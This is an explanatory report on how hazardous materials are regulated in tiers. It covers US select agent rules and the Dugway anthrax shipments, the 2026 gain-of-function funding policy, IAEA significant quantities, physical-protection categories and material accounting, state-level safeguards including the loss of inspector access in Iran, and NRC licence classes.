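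About 120 entities hold Tier 1 agents, so the top tier is not small. A laboratory needs only one Tier 1 organism to be in it. The share of registered entities in the top tier may rise now that the three *Brucella* species are off the select agent list, because they were among the agents that laboratories most often registered with CDC.

None of the 273 release reports involved illness or spread outside a laboratory. The definition of a release that CDC proposed in 2024 includes any failure of protective equipment in the presence of an agent, which could be a torn glove. Between 2004 and 2010, CDC received only about 90 reports a year. Laboratories may now be having more accidents or reporting a larger share of them, and the totals don't show which. Of the nine losses, eight were record-keeping errors, and the laboratory found the missing material in the other case.

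The lack of suspensions is just as ambiguous. It could mean that the laboratories are well run or that the regulator prefers to have problems corrected quietly. The number and seriousness of violations per inspection would be more informative than the number of punishments.

These figures exclude laboratories that should have registered but did not. Federal authorities have learned of at least 100 discoveries of select agents at unregistered sites since 2003, according to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*, an article on a September 2026 CDC notice. The most famous discovery came in 2014, when staff found decades-old vials of smallpox virus in a storeroom on the NIH campus.

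### The anthrax that was supposed to be dead

Registered laboratories can also make serious mistakes without knowing it. In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland grew live anthrax from a sample that Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army site in Utah registered with the programme, had shipped as inactivated. Dugway had been killing spores with radiation, testing a small part of each batch for growth and shipping the material for uses such as developing detectors.

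That July, a Defense Department review counted 86 laboratories, in the United States and seven other countries, that had received live spores over about a decade, and later counts were higher. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, though some workers took antibiotics as a precaution. The review found no agreed scientific standard for how much radiation to use or how to check that it had killed the spores.

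The White House had already ordered a safety stand-down at federal laboratories after several accidents in 2014, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Fast Track Action Committee Report* (2015). The stand-down did not uncover Dugway's error.

Dead anthrax is not a select agent, so once Dugway declared a batch inactivated, the material dropped from Tier 1, the strictest level, to no control at all, and the recipients needed neither registration nor security checks. This change depended on a single laboratory test, run by the laboratory that wanted to ship the material.

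Rules adopted in 2017 require laboratories to validate their inactivation procedures. In January 2024, CDC proposed that each laboratory confirm a procedure with its own data and then test treated samples for surviving pathogens. CDC left these proposals out of its December 2024 rule and promised to address them separately, but it does not appear to have finalized them.

### Names or functions

With a list, a laboratory can quickly check whether the rules apply, but the list covers only the agents someone has thought to include. The National Academies' *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) pointed out that natural variation and genetic modification make it unclear exactly what any such list covers. A scientist could make an unlisted virus more dangerous than many listed ones. New techniques also let people build viruses from genetic sequences, and the CDC acknowledges that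 this is getting easier.

Natural variants can also be hard to regulate. Monkeypox virus has two main branches, and only the more dangerous one, clade I, is regulated. CDC considered listing only clade I but kept the general name because common tests did not distinguish the two branches. A sample of unknown type therefore still counts as a select agent.

One commenter on the 2024 proposal urged CDC to replace the list with a risk-based programme. CDC answered that the law requires a list, though it might consider more tiers at the next review. A list entry can be broad. The one for hybrid coronaviruses covers any deliberate insertion of SARS virulence genes into the COVID-19 virus, but CDC still had to foresee that experiment in order to list it.

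In May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful, until a new policy was ready. The resulting *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated July 20, 2026, bans federal funding for research that both is capable of causing significant harm to society and aims at, achieves or carries a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment or the revival of an extinct agent.

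The outcomes are similar to the seven kinds of experiment named in a 2012 policy on risky research, which applied only to 15 listed agents and toxins. The new policy drops the list and covers any biological agent. Making an unlisted virus more contagious could therefore count as dangerous gain-of-function research even though it isn't Tier 1 work, while growing ordinary anthrax to test a vaccine can be Tier 1 work without being gain-of-function research of that kind.

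Researchers must first decide for themselves whether a project might fall under the ban and attest to their answer. A new federal review body examines borderline projects and may audit up to a quarter of the attestations that report no concern. An institution can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years after a violation. Companies that take no federal money are only encouraged to follow the policy, but the select agent rules, which are unchanged, still bind them.

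The policy is hard to apply because reviewers have to predict what an experiment will do. It counts an outcome as possible if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", and experts can disagree about that. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter controls, thinks agencies could apply the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive", quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology fears that the broad categories will stop work needed to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

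Much depends on guidance from the funding agencies. The policy gives them 120 days to issue it in one place and 180 in another. NIH's July 28 notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), kept all the projects the agency had flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until NIH sets its own requirements.

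## Nuclear material categories and significant quantities

The rules for most select agents set no minimum quantity, because a small sample of a microbe can grow into a large one. Plutonium and uranium do not multiply, so nuclear rules can assign tiers by weight. Two systems do this for the same material, and people often confuse them.

Safeguards are meant to detect diversion, in which a government secretly takes material from its civilian nuclear programme to make weapons. The IAEA plans its inspections around the significant quantity, the amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. Physical protection is meant to stop criminals, terrorists or dishonest employees from stealing material. States sort material into Categories I, II and III to determine how strictly to guard it.

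### Significant quantities and timeliness goals

The significant quantities in the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary allow for material lost during processing. They depend on whether the material is direct-use, like plutonium, or indirect-use, which would need further enrichment or time in a reactor before it could be used in a nuclear explosive. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share.

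Each material also has a timeliness goal, the period within which inspectors should detect the sudden loss of one significant quantity.

| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | One month, or three months if irradiated |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg | One month, or three months if irradiated |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month, or three months if irradiated |
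| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium | One year |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | One year |

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) quotes these goals from an earlier edition of the glossary. The goals roughly follow the IAEA's estimates of how long a well-prepared state would need to turn each material into weapon components. But for plutonium metal, the estimate is seven to ten days, much less than the one-month goal.

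The values for uranium refer to the uranium-235 it contains, so ordinary reactor fuel enriched to 4% reaches a significant quantity at 1,875 kg of uranium. The treatment of uranium changes abruptly at 20% enrichment. A stock containing 30 kg of uranium-235 is 0.4 of a significant quantity at 19.9% enrichment, with a detection goal of one year, but 1.2 significant quantities at 20%, with a detection goal of one month.

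An older IAEA rule has no jump at 20% enrichment. The agency's 1965 safeguards system, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, lets a state ask for small stocks to be exempt, up to a total of 1 kg of plutonium and enriched uranium. Uranium at 20% or above counts as its weight multiplied by its enrichment. Below 20%, it counts as its weight multiplied by five times the square of its enrichment, so 100 kg at 4% counts as 0.8 kg. The two formulas agree at 20%, where each gives 0.2 kg per kilogram of uranium.

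### Categories I to III

The categories come from the IAEA's recommendations on physical protection (INFCIRC/225). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reproduces the current version in *Appendix M to Part 110* of its regulations. Uranium weights again refer to the isotope named.

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, unirradiated | 2 kg or more | Between 500 g and 2 kg | More than 15 g, up to 500 g |
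| Uranium-233, unirradiated | 2 kg or more | Between 500 g and 2 kg | More than 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-235, enriched to 20% or more, unirradiated | 5 kg or more | Between 1 kg and 5 kg | More than 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235, enriched to 10–20%, unirradiated | – | 10 kg or more | Between 1 kg and 10 kg |
| Uranium-235, enriched to less than 10%, unirradiated | – | – | 10 kg or more |
| Irradiated fuel made from natural or depleted uranium, thorium or uranium enriched to less than 10% | – | Any amount | – |

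Smaller quantities still need protection under "prudent management practice". The categories determine the barriers around stored material and the precautions for international transport. The 1980 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, as printed in East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1987), requires escorts to watch Category I shipments constantly and stay in close contact with response forces.

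Irradiation lowers the category of some fuel because used fuel is dangerous to approach. Fuel that was Category I or II when fresh may drop one category while its radiation exceeds 1 gray per hour at one metre, enough to deliver a lethal dose within several hours. The rule assumes that the risk of death would deter a thief. The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2024), a plan for the next revision of the recommendations, lists concerns about this "self-protection" among the reasons for the previous revision, along with changes in the terrorist threat.

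The recommendations do not bind states, and national rules differ in detail. Canada's *Nuclear Security Regulations* (2006), for example, sort low-enriched irradiated fuel by the plutonium it contains, with more than 500 g in Category II and smaller amounts in Category III. The Canadian quantities are totals for each kind of material, so an operator cannot lower the category by dividing a stock among several containers.

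### Three kilograms of plutonium

A laboratory with 3 kg of unirradiated plutonium holds Category I material for physical protection purposes, because the amount exceeds the 2 kg boundary. For safeguards purposes, it holds 0.375 of a significant quantity, which is 8 kg for plutonium.

The two thresholds differ because the category determines how strongly to guard one store, while the significant quantity determines how large a loss inspectors should be able to detect. A thief might steal from several stores, which is a reason to guard each one strictly even if it holds less than a significant quantity. Guarding small amounts strictly is also feasible, since the same walls and guards can protect 2 kg or 8 kg. Detecting smaller losses, however, takes more inspection work, and the instruments at some plants are not accurate enough.

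The laboratory's plutonium is still under safeguards at 0.375 of a significant quantity because it exceeds the 1 kg exemption limit. The state has to account for it, and inspectors can verify it. A state could also divert fractions of a significant quantity from several sites, which *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1995) lists among the diversions that are difficult to detect. The state takes on no new duty at 8 kg, so the significant quantity is more a planning unit than a boundary between tiers.

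### Who set the values

Safeguards agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty call for the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" but do not define either phrase. The IAEA left the definitions to the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), a panel of outside experts appointed by the IAEA's director general. In 1977 SAGSI proposed numbers for the quantity, the detection time, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. According to Cochran, SAGSI carefully described them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, and the IAEA accepted them as such.

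The provisional quantities are still in use. A British energy minister told Parliament in 1990 that the IAEA's member states accepted the definition (Hansard, 1990).

The categories are slightly older than the significant quantities. A panel of experts convened by the IAEA's director general wrote the first recommendations in 1972, and the agency has revised them several times since, most recently in 2011. *Should INFCIRC/225/Rev.3 Categorization of Nuclear Material Be Revised?*, an article on the third revision, observed that the guidance on categories had remained largely unchanged while the rest of the recommendations evolved, and called for a new table that dealt better with materials containing plutonium. The the boundary for Category I plutonium is still 2 kg, as it was in the 1980 convention.

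A further revision is due in 2029. The IAEA's list of planned changes includes subjects such as computer security and insider threats, but not the category table. Lackner (2025), in *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13*, argues for modest changes because so many laws and agreements cite the document. Some agreements require states to follow all future revisions, while others refer to one particular version. A new table would therefore change some states' obligations immediately and leave others bound by the old one.

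### From a quantity to an inspection plan

SAGSI's guidelines recommend a 90 to 95% chance of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity, with a false alarm rate below 5%. The timeliness goals imply roughly monthly checks on unirradiated plutonium, quarterly checks on plutonium in used fuel and yearly checks on low-enriched uranium. Cochran wrote in 2005 that limited money and resistance from member states kept inspections less frequent than the goals implied. The IAEA allows longer intervals in states where it has concluded that there are no undeclared nuclear activities.

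For material in sealed containers, the detection probability determines how many containers to check. In a hypothetical store of 100 cans, each holding 2 kg of plutonium, a state would have to empty four cans to divert 8 kg. If inspectors choose cans at random and their instruments always detect an empty one, they must measure 44 cans to have a 90% chance of finding at least one of the four. If the significant quantity were 4 kg instead of 8 kg, the state would have to empty only two cans, and inspectors would have to measure 69 to have the same chance of finding one.

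### How material accounting works

Most plants that process nuclear material handle powders, liquids or gases, which inspectors cannot count. There the main check is an account like that of a warehouse. The operator takes the opening stock, adds receipts and subtracts shipments and other removals, which gives the amount that should be present. It then measures the closing stock. The difference is called material unaccounted for:

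Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts the year with 100 kg, receives 50 kg and ships 45 kg should have 105 kg. If it measures 104.2 kg, 0.8 kg is unaccounted for. The IAEA checks at least some of the operator's figures with its own measurements, because a state that diverted material could also falsify the records.

At a site that only stores sealed items, the IAEA expects no difference between the recorded and physical inventory and treats any difference as a problem to investigate. At a processing plant it expects some difference, positive or negative, because every weighing and chemical analysis has an error, powder sticks inside pipes, and scrap and waste are hard to measure. The agency's standards for the error in a whole account range from 0.2% at uranium enrichment plants to 1% at reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium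 from used fuel. The standard for separate waste stores is 25%.

A missing kilogram may therefore be stuck in a pipe, or someone may have taken it. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) notes that the difference can grow for years and that sometimes only dismantling and cleaning the equipment can resolve it. Until then, inspectors must choose between raising a possible false alarm and missing the deadline for timely detection.

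### Why large plants are a problem

The significant quantity is a fixed weight, but measurement error grows with the amount a plant handles. A 1% error on 100 kg of plutonium is 1 kg, well below the significant quantity of 8 kg. A large reprocessing plant takes in about 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, containing roughly 8 tonnes of plutonium. A 1% error on that amount is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

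Kuperman and colleagues give 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities, as the smallest loss that a year's accounts at such a plant could be expected to reveal. That figure implies a standard error of about 75 kg. To keep false alarms down to 5%, inspectors can raise an alarm only when at least 123 kg appears to be missing. A real loss has to be about twice that size to trigger the alarm 95% of the time. By the same arithmetic, losing one significant quantity would trigger it about 6% of the time, compared with 5% when nothing is missing.

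The IAEA adopted a more relaxed goal for large plants than SAGSI's, based on what its measurements could detect. The significant quantity stayed at 8 kg, but the IAEA could not reliably detect a loss that small from these plants' accounts.

The Office of Technology Assessment answered that critics were wrong to treat the measurement error as an amount a state could safely take, because a state cannot know in advance whether the measurement will be too high or too low. If it takes 80 kg and the measurement is 80 kg too low, the accounts will show 160 kg missing. Deterrence may also need less than a 90% chance of detection, and even a 50% chance may be enough.

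This works well for a diversion about as large as the error but poorly for a single significant quantity, because taking 8 kg barely changes an account that may already be wrong by 75 kg in either direction. The IAEA's own description of its safeguards from the early 1980s called deterrence a subsidiary purpose and said that safeguards were valuable chiefly as evidence that a country was keeping its commitments. A 6% chance of an alarm gives other countries little such evidence.

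Inspectors supplement yearly accounts with seals and cameras, though Kuperman and colleagues point out that these cannot cover all the pipes, valves and tanks in a reprocessing plant. More frequent accounts would help, because less plutonium passes through in a week than in a year and the error is correspondingly smaller. But a full stocktaking at a large plant takes about a week, so weekly accounts would have to rely on instruments that measure material during processing.

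### Are the significant quantities too high?

Critics have argued for decades that the IAEA's significant quantities are too high. Cochran and colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, called the values for direct-use material technically indefensible and proposed cutting them by a factor of about eight. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) attributes the difference to assumptions about the adversary.

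One defence of the significant quantity is that it is a planning value that includes processing losses, and that people misread it as the minimum needed for a weapon. The Office of Technology Assessment agreed that the Energy Department's 4 kg was not directly comparable because of these losses, but added that much of the lost material could be recovered. Losses may therefore explain only part of the gap between the two figures.

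Cost is the more practical reason to keep the current value. Moore estimates that halving the plutonium value would require about twice as many inspections, which the chronically underfunded IAEA could hardly afford without more money from its member states. That makes any change politically contentious. Doubling is probably too simple an estimate, since the work for the hypothetical store of 100 cans would rise by a little over half.

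Neither defence shows that 8 kg is technically correct, and Moore accepts that there is arguably a hole in the system if a state could divert enough for a weapon without exceeding the current values. A lower value would make the most difference at storage sites and small plants, where inspectors can detect losses below 8 kg. It would change little at the largest reprocessing plants unless measurement also improved, because their yearly accounts cannot reliably reveal a loss of even 8 kg.

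### Why weight works at all

Despite these disputes, nuclear material is unusually well suited to tiers based on quantity. It is a physical substance that nobody can copy or send over a wire. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, so a state has to make it in a reactor and separate it from the used fuel. Few sites handle such material in bulk. Kuperman and colleagues counted about 25 operating plants worldwide for enrichment, reprocessing and the manufacture of plutonium fuel.

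Inspectors can also measure nuclear material by weighing containers, analysing samples or detecting radiation from outside. Most importantly, the material is conserved. Moving a kilogram from one building to another leaves a kilogram less in the first, and the small changes from radioactive decay are predictable. Inspectors can therefore compare records from different sites. If one plant reports shipping 100 kg and the next reports receiving 95 kg, someone has to explain the 5 kg difference.

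Nuclear material accounting can detect losses only from recorded material. The IAEA had reported no safeguards violations in Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War, but inspectors discovered an extensive secret nuclear weapons programme there afterwards.

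## Safeguards intensity set for each state

Iraq's secret programme went unnoticed even though Iraq had an agreement with the IAEA covering all its nuclear material. Inspectors regularly visited declared sites, including Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. After the 1991 war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they learned that Iraq had been working on uranium enrichment in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at undeclared sites.

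Since 1971 the standard safeguards agreement has applied to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, whether or not the state declares it. In practice, inspectors mostly checked that declared material was where the state said it was, which tests whether a declaration is correct but not whether it is complete. According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), the agency's Board of Governors, on which 35 countries now sit, reaffirmed in 1992 the right to ensure that all material covered by the agreement was under safeguards. In 1995 the board decided that the system should test completeness as well as correctness, and the IAEA wrote its first evaluation of a whole state.

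### The agreements that sort states

What the IAEA may check in a country depends first on which agreements the country has signed. The table uses 2024 figures from the IAEA and JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency, except for the number of small quantities protocols, which the IAEA counted in June 2025.

| Agreement | Who has it | What the IAEA can check |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement | 182 states, nearly all the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons | All declared nuclear material and facilities |
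| Additional protocol | 137 of those states, and a few others | Also mines, research sites, equipment factories and other buildings at nuclear sites |
| Small quantities protocol | About 100 states with a comprehensive agreement and little or no nuclear activity | Much less than under the full agreement, and almost nothing under the original version |
| Voluntary offer agreement | The five nuclear-weapon states in the NPT | Facilities the IAEA selects from those the state offers |
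| Item-specific agreement | India, Israel and Pakistan | Only the reactors, material or equipment the agreement covers |

Under a comprehensive agreement, the state reports its nuclear material and the design of its facilities, and inspectors verify both on site. The IAEA can request a special inspection at other locations, but inspectors can enter only if the state lets them in. North Korea refused such a request in 1993.

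The additional protocol, which the Board approved in 1997, was the main legal response to Iraq. A state that adopts it also reports on activities that need no nuclear material, such as making parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit the sites of these activities, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take swabs that may reveal traces of enriched uranium. The protocol gives inspectors better ways to find material that the safeguards agreement already covers, but does not extend the agreement to any more material. States choose whether to sign, and 47 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had no protocol in force in June 2025.

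The nuclear-weapon states have given up much less. The NPT lets them keep weapons, so inspections cannot show that all their material is in peaceful use. According to JAEA, the IAEA applied safeguards at only ten selected facilities across the five countries in 2024, and the agreements let a state withdraw material from safeguards. The states with the largest stocks of weapons material receive some of the lightest inspection because the legal tiers reflect the bargain in the NPT more than the hazard.

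### Small quantities protocols

The small quantities protocol suspends most provisions of a comprehensive safeguards agreement for states with almost no nuclear material. The original version was open to states with, for example, less than 10 tonnes of natural uranium and no nuclear material in a facility. It suspended their duty to send the IAEA an initial inventory and the IAEA's right to inspect them.

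This made the boundary very hard to police. A state qualified because it had little material, but the protocol suspended the reports and inspections that could have confirmed it. A state could also start building a reactor and keep the protocol until shortly before the fuel arrived.

In September 2005 the Board revised the protocol's text. States with an existing or planned facility no longer qualify, and those that do qualify must send an initial inventory and accept inspections. The Board could not impose the revised text on states that already had the original, so each had to agree to the change by an exchange of letters. In July 2014, 42 states still had an operative original protocol. By June 2025 there were 13, while 86 had the revised text, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). During the preceding year,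 five states switched to the revised text, and Saudi Arabia, which has been building a small research reactor, gave up its protocol.

The IAEA has recently put more pressure on the rest. Until 2023, it concluded each year that declared material in these states remained in peaceful use. For 2024, it drew no conclusion for 15 states. It withheld the conclusion because it could neither see an inventory nor inspect, and it did not need to suspect any of them to do so.

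### From evaluation to inspection plan

The IAEA decides how often and how closely to inspect each state, within the limits of that state's safeguards agreement. It used to rely mainly on the Safeguards Criteria, a list of activities to carry out at each type of facility. Since 2004 it has used the term "state-level concept" for planning safeguards around a state's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole.

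A country might have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, an additional protocol, several power reactors and a factory that makes their fuel, but no plant to enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel.

In a state evaluation, an IAEA team compares a country's declarations with inspection results, satellite images, trade data, published research and information from other governments. It looks for inconsistencies, such as research on plutonium chemistry that doesn't fit the declared programme, and asks the country to explain them.

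**State-specific factors.** The team may take six things into account:

- the type of agreement and the conclusion the IAEA has drawn
- the country's nuclear facilities and related technical capabilities
- the quality of its own system for accounting for nuclear material
- the IAEA's ability to use particular measures there, such as remote cameras
- the nature and scope of its cooperation
- the IAEA's past experience in the country

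In an acquisition path analysis, analysts work out how a country could obtain material for a weapon. It could take used fuel from a reactor and extract the plutonium in a secret plant, or divert uranium from the fuel factory and enrich it secretly. For each path, the analysts estimate how long the country would need, using a standard model of a secret plant and the time such a plant takes to process one significant quantity. They consider whether the country has the necessary industry and knowledge, but not whether its government wants a weapon.

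The IAEA classes a path as near term if it takes two years or less, medium term if it takes between two and five, and long term beyond that. If an estimate shifts from 23 months to 25, the path moves from near term to medium term, which can lower the IAEA's detection goal for it.

**Technical objectives.** The IAEA sets a coverage goal for each path, with the highest for short paths that involve sensitive material or processes. It then assigns a target to each step. On the plutonium path, one objective is to detect the removal of used fuel from the reactor, and another is to detect a secret extraction plant.

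**Choice of measures.** Cameras, seals and inspections can address the first objective. The second requires satellite images, analysis of imports and research, and visits under the additional protocol. The team tries to meet several objectives in one trip, for example by inspecting two facilities that are close together.

Several levels of managers and a departmental committee review the safeguards approach for each country before the head of safeguards approves it. The team then turns it into an annual plan of activities and consults the country about work on its territory.

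At the end of each year, the IAEA considers whether it did enough of the planned work and resolved any anomalies. If it found no sign of a violation, it reports a conclusion for the country.

Countries with other agreements go through similar steps, but the path analysis covers only the material or facilities under safeguards.

### The broader conclusion

If a country has only a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA can conclude at most that its declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. If the country also has an additional protocol, the IAEA can conclude that all its nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. The agency first drew this "broader conclusion" in 1999. To draw it, the agency must find no sign that declared material has been diverted and no sign of undeclared material or activities.

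A broader conclusion can reduce routine inspection because some material is useful for weapons only after further processing. Used reactor fuel, for example, must first go through an extraction plant. If the IAEA is confident that a country has no secret extraction plant, it can extend its goal for detecting missing used fuel from three months to a year. A reactor that would otherwise get a visit every quarter may then need only one full check a year, plus occasional visits at short notice. The IAEA calls this combination integrated safeguards, and in 2024 it applied them in 71 of the 75 countries with a broader conclusion.

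It is harder to establish how much effort this saves overall. The IAEA gave no figures for the effect of its latest method for planning inspections. It said only that the expected yearly number of field activities stayed the same or fell in almost all the countries concerned, and rose slightly in a few. All of these countries already had the broader conclusion, and the IAEA was comparing two versions of the state-level concept, so the comparison does not measure how much inspection falls when a country first receives the conclusion.

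The budget also affects these plans. In the five years before its 2014 document, the IAEA took on 14% more nuclear material and 136 more facilities and other locations without a matching increase in resources. It has said the new method had to stay within the existing budget. According to a video described in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states in 2025, or fewer than 16 per state on average.

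The number of countries with the broader conclusion has stopped growing for now. For 2024, 75 of the 137 countries with both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol had it. For 61 of the others, the IAEA could vouch only for declared material, and for one, which still had the original small quantities protocol, it drew no conclusion. *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reports that for 2025, 75 countries had the conclusion and evaluation was continuing for 63.

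A country can also lose the conclusion through no fault of its own. Ukraine did not receive it for 2025 because the war kept inspectors from some of its declared material, although the IAEA found nothing that suggested a weapons programme.

### The dispute over objectivity

In September 2012 the IAEA's member states asked the agency's staff, the Secretariat, to explain the state-level concept. Russia, the most prominent critic, and several other countries feared that officials would judge a government's intentions, rely on intelligence from its rivals and treat countries with identical agreements differently. Using the same checklist everywhere may waste inspectors' time, but it lets a country see that its neighbour's reactor gets the same treatment. Russia had little to fear for its own facilities, since it is one of the five states with a voluntary offer agreement, but it had an interest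 in who controlled the system.

Board members raised more questions after the Secretariat's report of August 2013, and the staff held six technical meetings with member states before issuing a much longer document in August 2014. In it, the Secretariat promised that the concept would create no new rights or duties and that accounting for nuclear material would remain at the core. Most information would still come from the countries and from inspections, and the agency would check anything supplied by others. The IAEA also declared its list of six factors exhaustive.

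That last promise was probably the most useful to the critics, because it rules out treating a country more harshly for its alliances or form of government. It still leaves room for judgement, because while anyone can look up which agreement a country has signed, its "cooperation" is open to interpretation. A government that takes months to answer a question may be hiding something or may have only two people in its nuclear office. The finished inspection approaches are internal documents, so a country that suspects unfair treatment cannot compare its own with another country's.

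The strongest evidence that the early approaches were uneven is that the IAEA itself began a project in 2019 to make the path analyses and the resulting approaches more consistent. The project produced the standard model of a secret plant, common goals for covering paths and new software. Experts from 13 countries, including Russia, and from the European Commission assisted. The agency had applied the method to 45 countries by June 2025 and reported "consistent, well documented, and reproducible results".

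Russia's help suggests that the debate had moved from whether to use the concept to how to apply it. The General Conference, which includes all member states, has since welcomed the 2014 clarifications. The evidence on consistency is still the IAEA's assessment of its own work. All 45 countries had the broader conclusion, which makes them the easier cases. The IAEA is still adapting the method for countries without that conclusion, where a decision to inspect more is more likely to cause a dispute.

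### Iran and the loss of access

Iran has had a comprehensive agreement since 1974, and at times it also applied the additional protocol without ratifying it. In February 2021 it stopped applying the protocol and stopped following a rule that requires states to provide design information as soon as they decide to build a nuclear facility. Inspectors could no longer visit the workshops that made centrifuges, but they continued to verify uranium at the declared plants.

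IAEA inspectors lost most of their access in Iran in June 2025. On June 12 the agency's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect the plant on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined on June 22. The agency withdrew its inspectors, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. A September agreement on resuming inspections lasted until November 20, when Iran cancelled it after the Board passed a critical resolution. Nineteen of the Board's 35 members voted for the resolution, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

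The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when the bombing started. At 60%, that would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency's goal is to check such material every month. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that by mid-November 2026 the agency had not checked the material for 17 months and still did not know where the Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

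Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September 2026 as part of regular quarterly checks. Its operating reactor uses Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%. The IAEA is therefore making regular checks on ordinary reactor fuel and none on material close to weapons grade, which is the opposite of a graded approach. A state-level plan can call for more inspections where the risk is higher, but the IAEA cannot carry them out unless the state grants access.

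Other sources of information are a poor substitute for inspections. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) says that satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored some of its highly enriched uranium. The images cannot show what the vehicles were carrying. The longer inspectors are absent, the harder it will be to reconstruct what happened to the stock, even if Iran eventually lets them back in.

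Iran blames the attacks for the halt in inspections. It told the IAEA in November 2026 that talks on monitoring could not proceed under American threats, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). It also argues that its enemies could use inspection findings to choose targets. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling" and point out that the IAEA sees no technical obstacle to resuming inspections, as The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* reports.

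Iran's fear is most understandable when it concerns the location of its enriched uranium, which is also what inspectors most need to know. The fear is a weaker reason to keep inspectors out of undamaged sites whose locations are well known, such as the Tehran research reactor. The IAEA had no access to that reactor in the months before its June 2026 report.

That month the IAEA's Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, for a resolution stressing that Iran cannot suspend its agreement unilaterally. The Board can refer the matter to the UN Security Council, but it cannot force entry. Iran could also end the agreement lawfully by leaving the NPT, which requires three months' notice, because a comprehensive agreement lasts only as long as the state remains a member of the treaty. Iranian members of parliament were debating withdrawal in November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible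 shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

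## Licence classes for nuclear facilities

Unlike the IAEA, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can refuse permission to build or operate a commercial reactor. It sorts reactors into a commercial class and a research and medical class, and it licenses fuel plants separately.

### What decides the class

Section 103 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 covers facilities with an industrial or commercial purpose, and section 104 mainly covers medical therapy and research. For research reactors, the U.S. Code directs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to impose "only such minimum amount of regulation" as will protect health, safety and national security while permitting "widespread and diverse research and development".

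A facility's licence class therefore depends on its purpose, which the NRC measures by how the operator spends its money. A research reactor used to be classed as commercial if more than half of its annual costs went to producing goods, energy or services for sale. NRC's *Cost Expenditure Criteria for Research and Development Utilization Facilities* (2026) replaced that threshold in April 2026 to match a 2024 law. A reactor now stays in the research class if no more than 75% of its costs go to selling services and energy, and no more than 50% to selling energy alone. Sales of research and training do not count.

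Suppose a university spends $10 million a year on its reactor, including $6 million on irradiating materials for industrial customers. Under the old rule it needed a commercial licence, and under the new one it needs a research licence, although the reactor and its surroundings are the same. A commercial licence requires review by an independent expert committee and a mandatory hearing, and it lasts at most 40 years. The change probably has little practical effect. The NRC had 32 licensees in the research class, expected no new applicants as a result and put the total savings at about $44,000.

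A facility's licensed purpose was once a much less reliable guide to its hazard. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, licensed large power stations as research and development projects because it had never made the formal finding of "practical value" that the Atomic Energy Act required for a commercial licence. Congress dropped that requirement in 1970.

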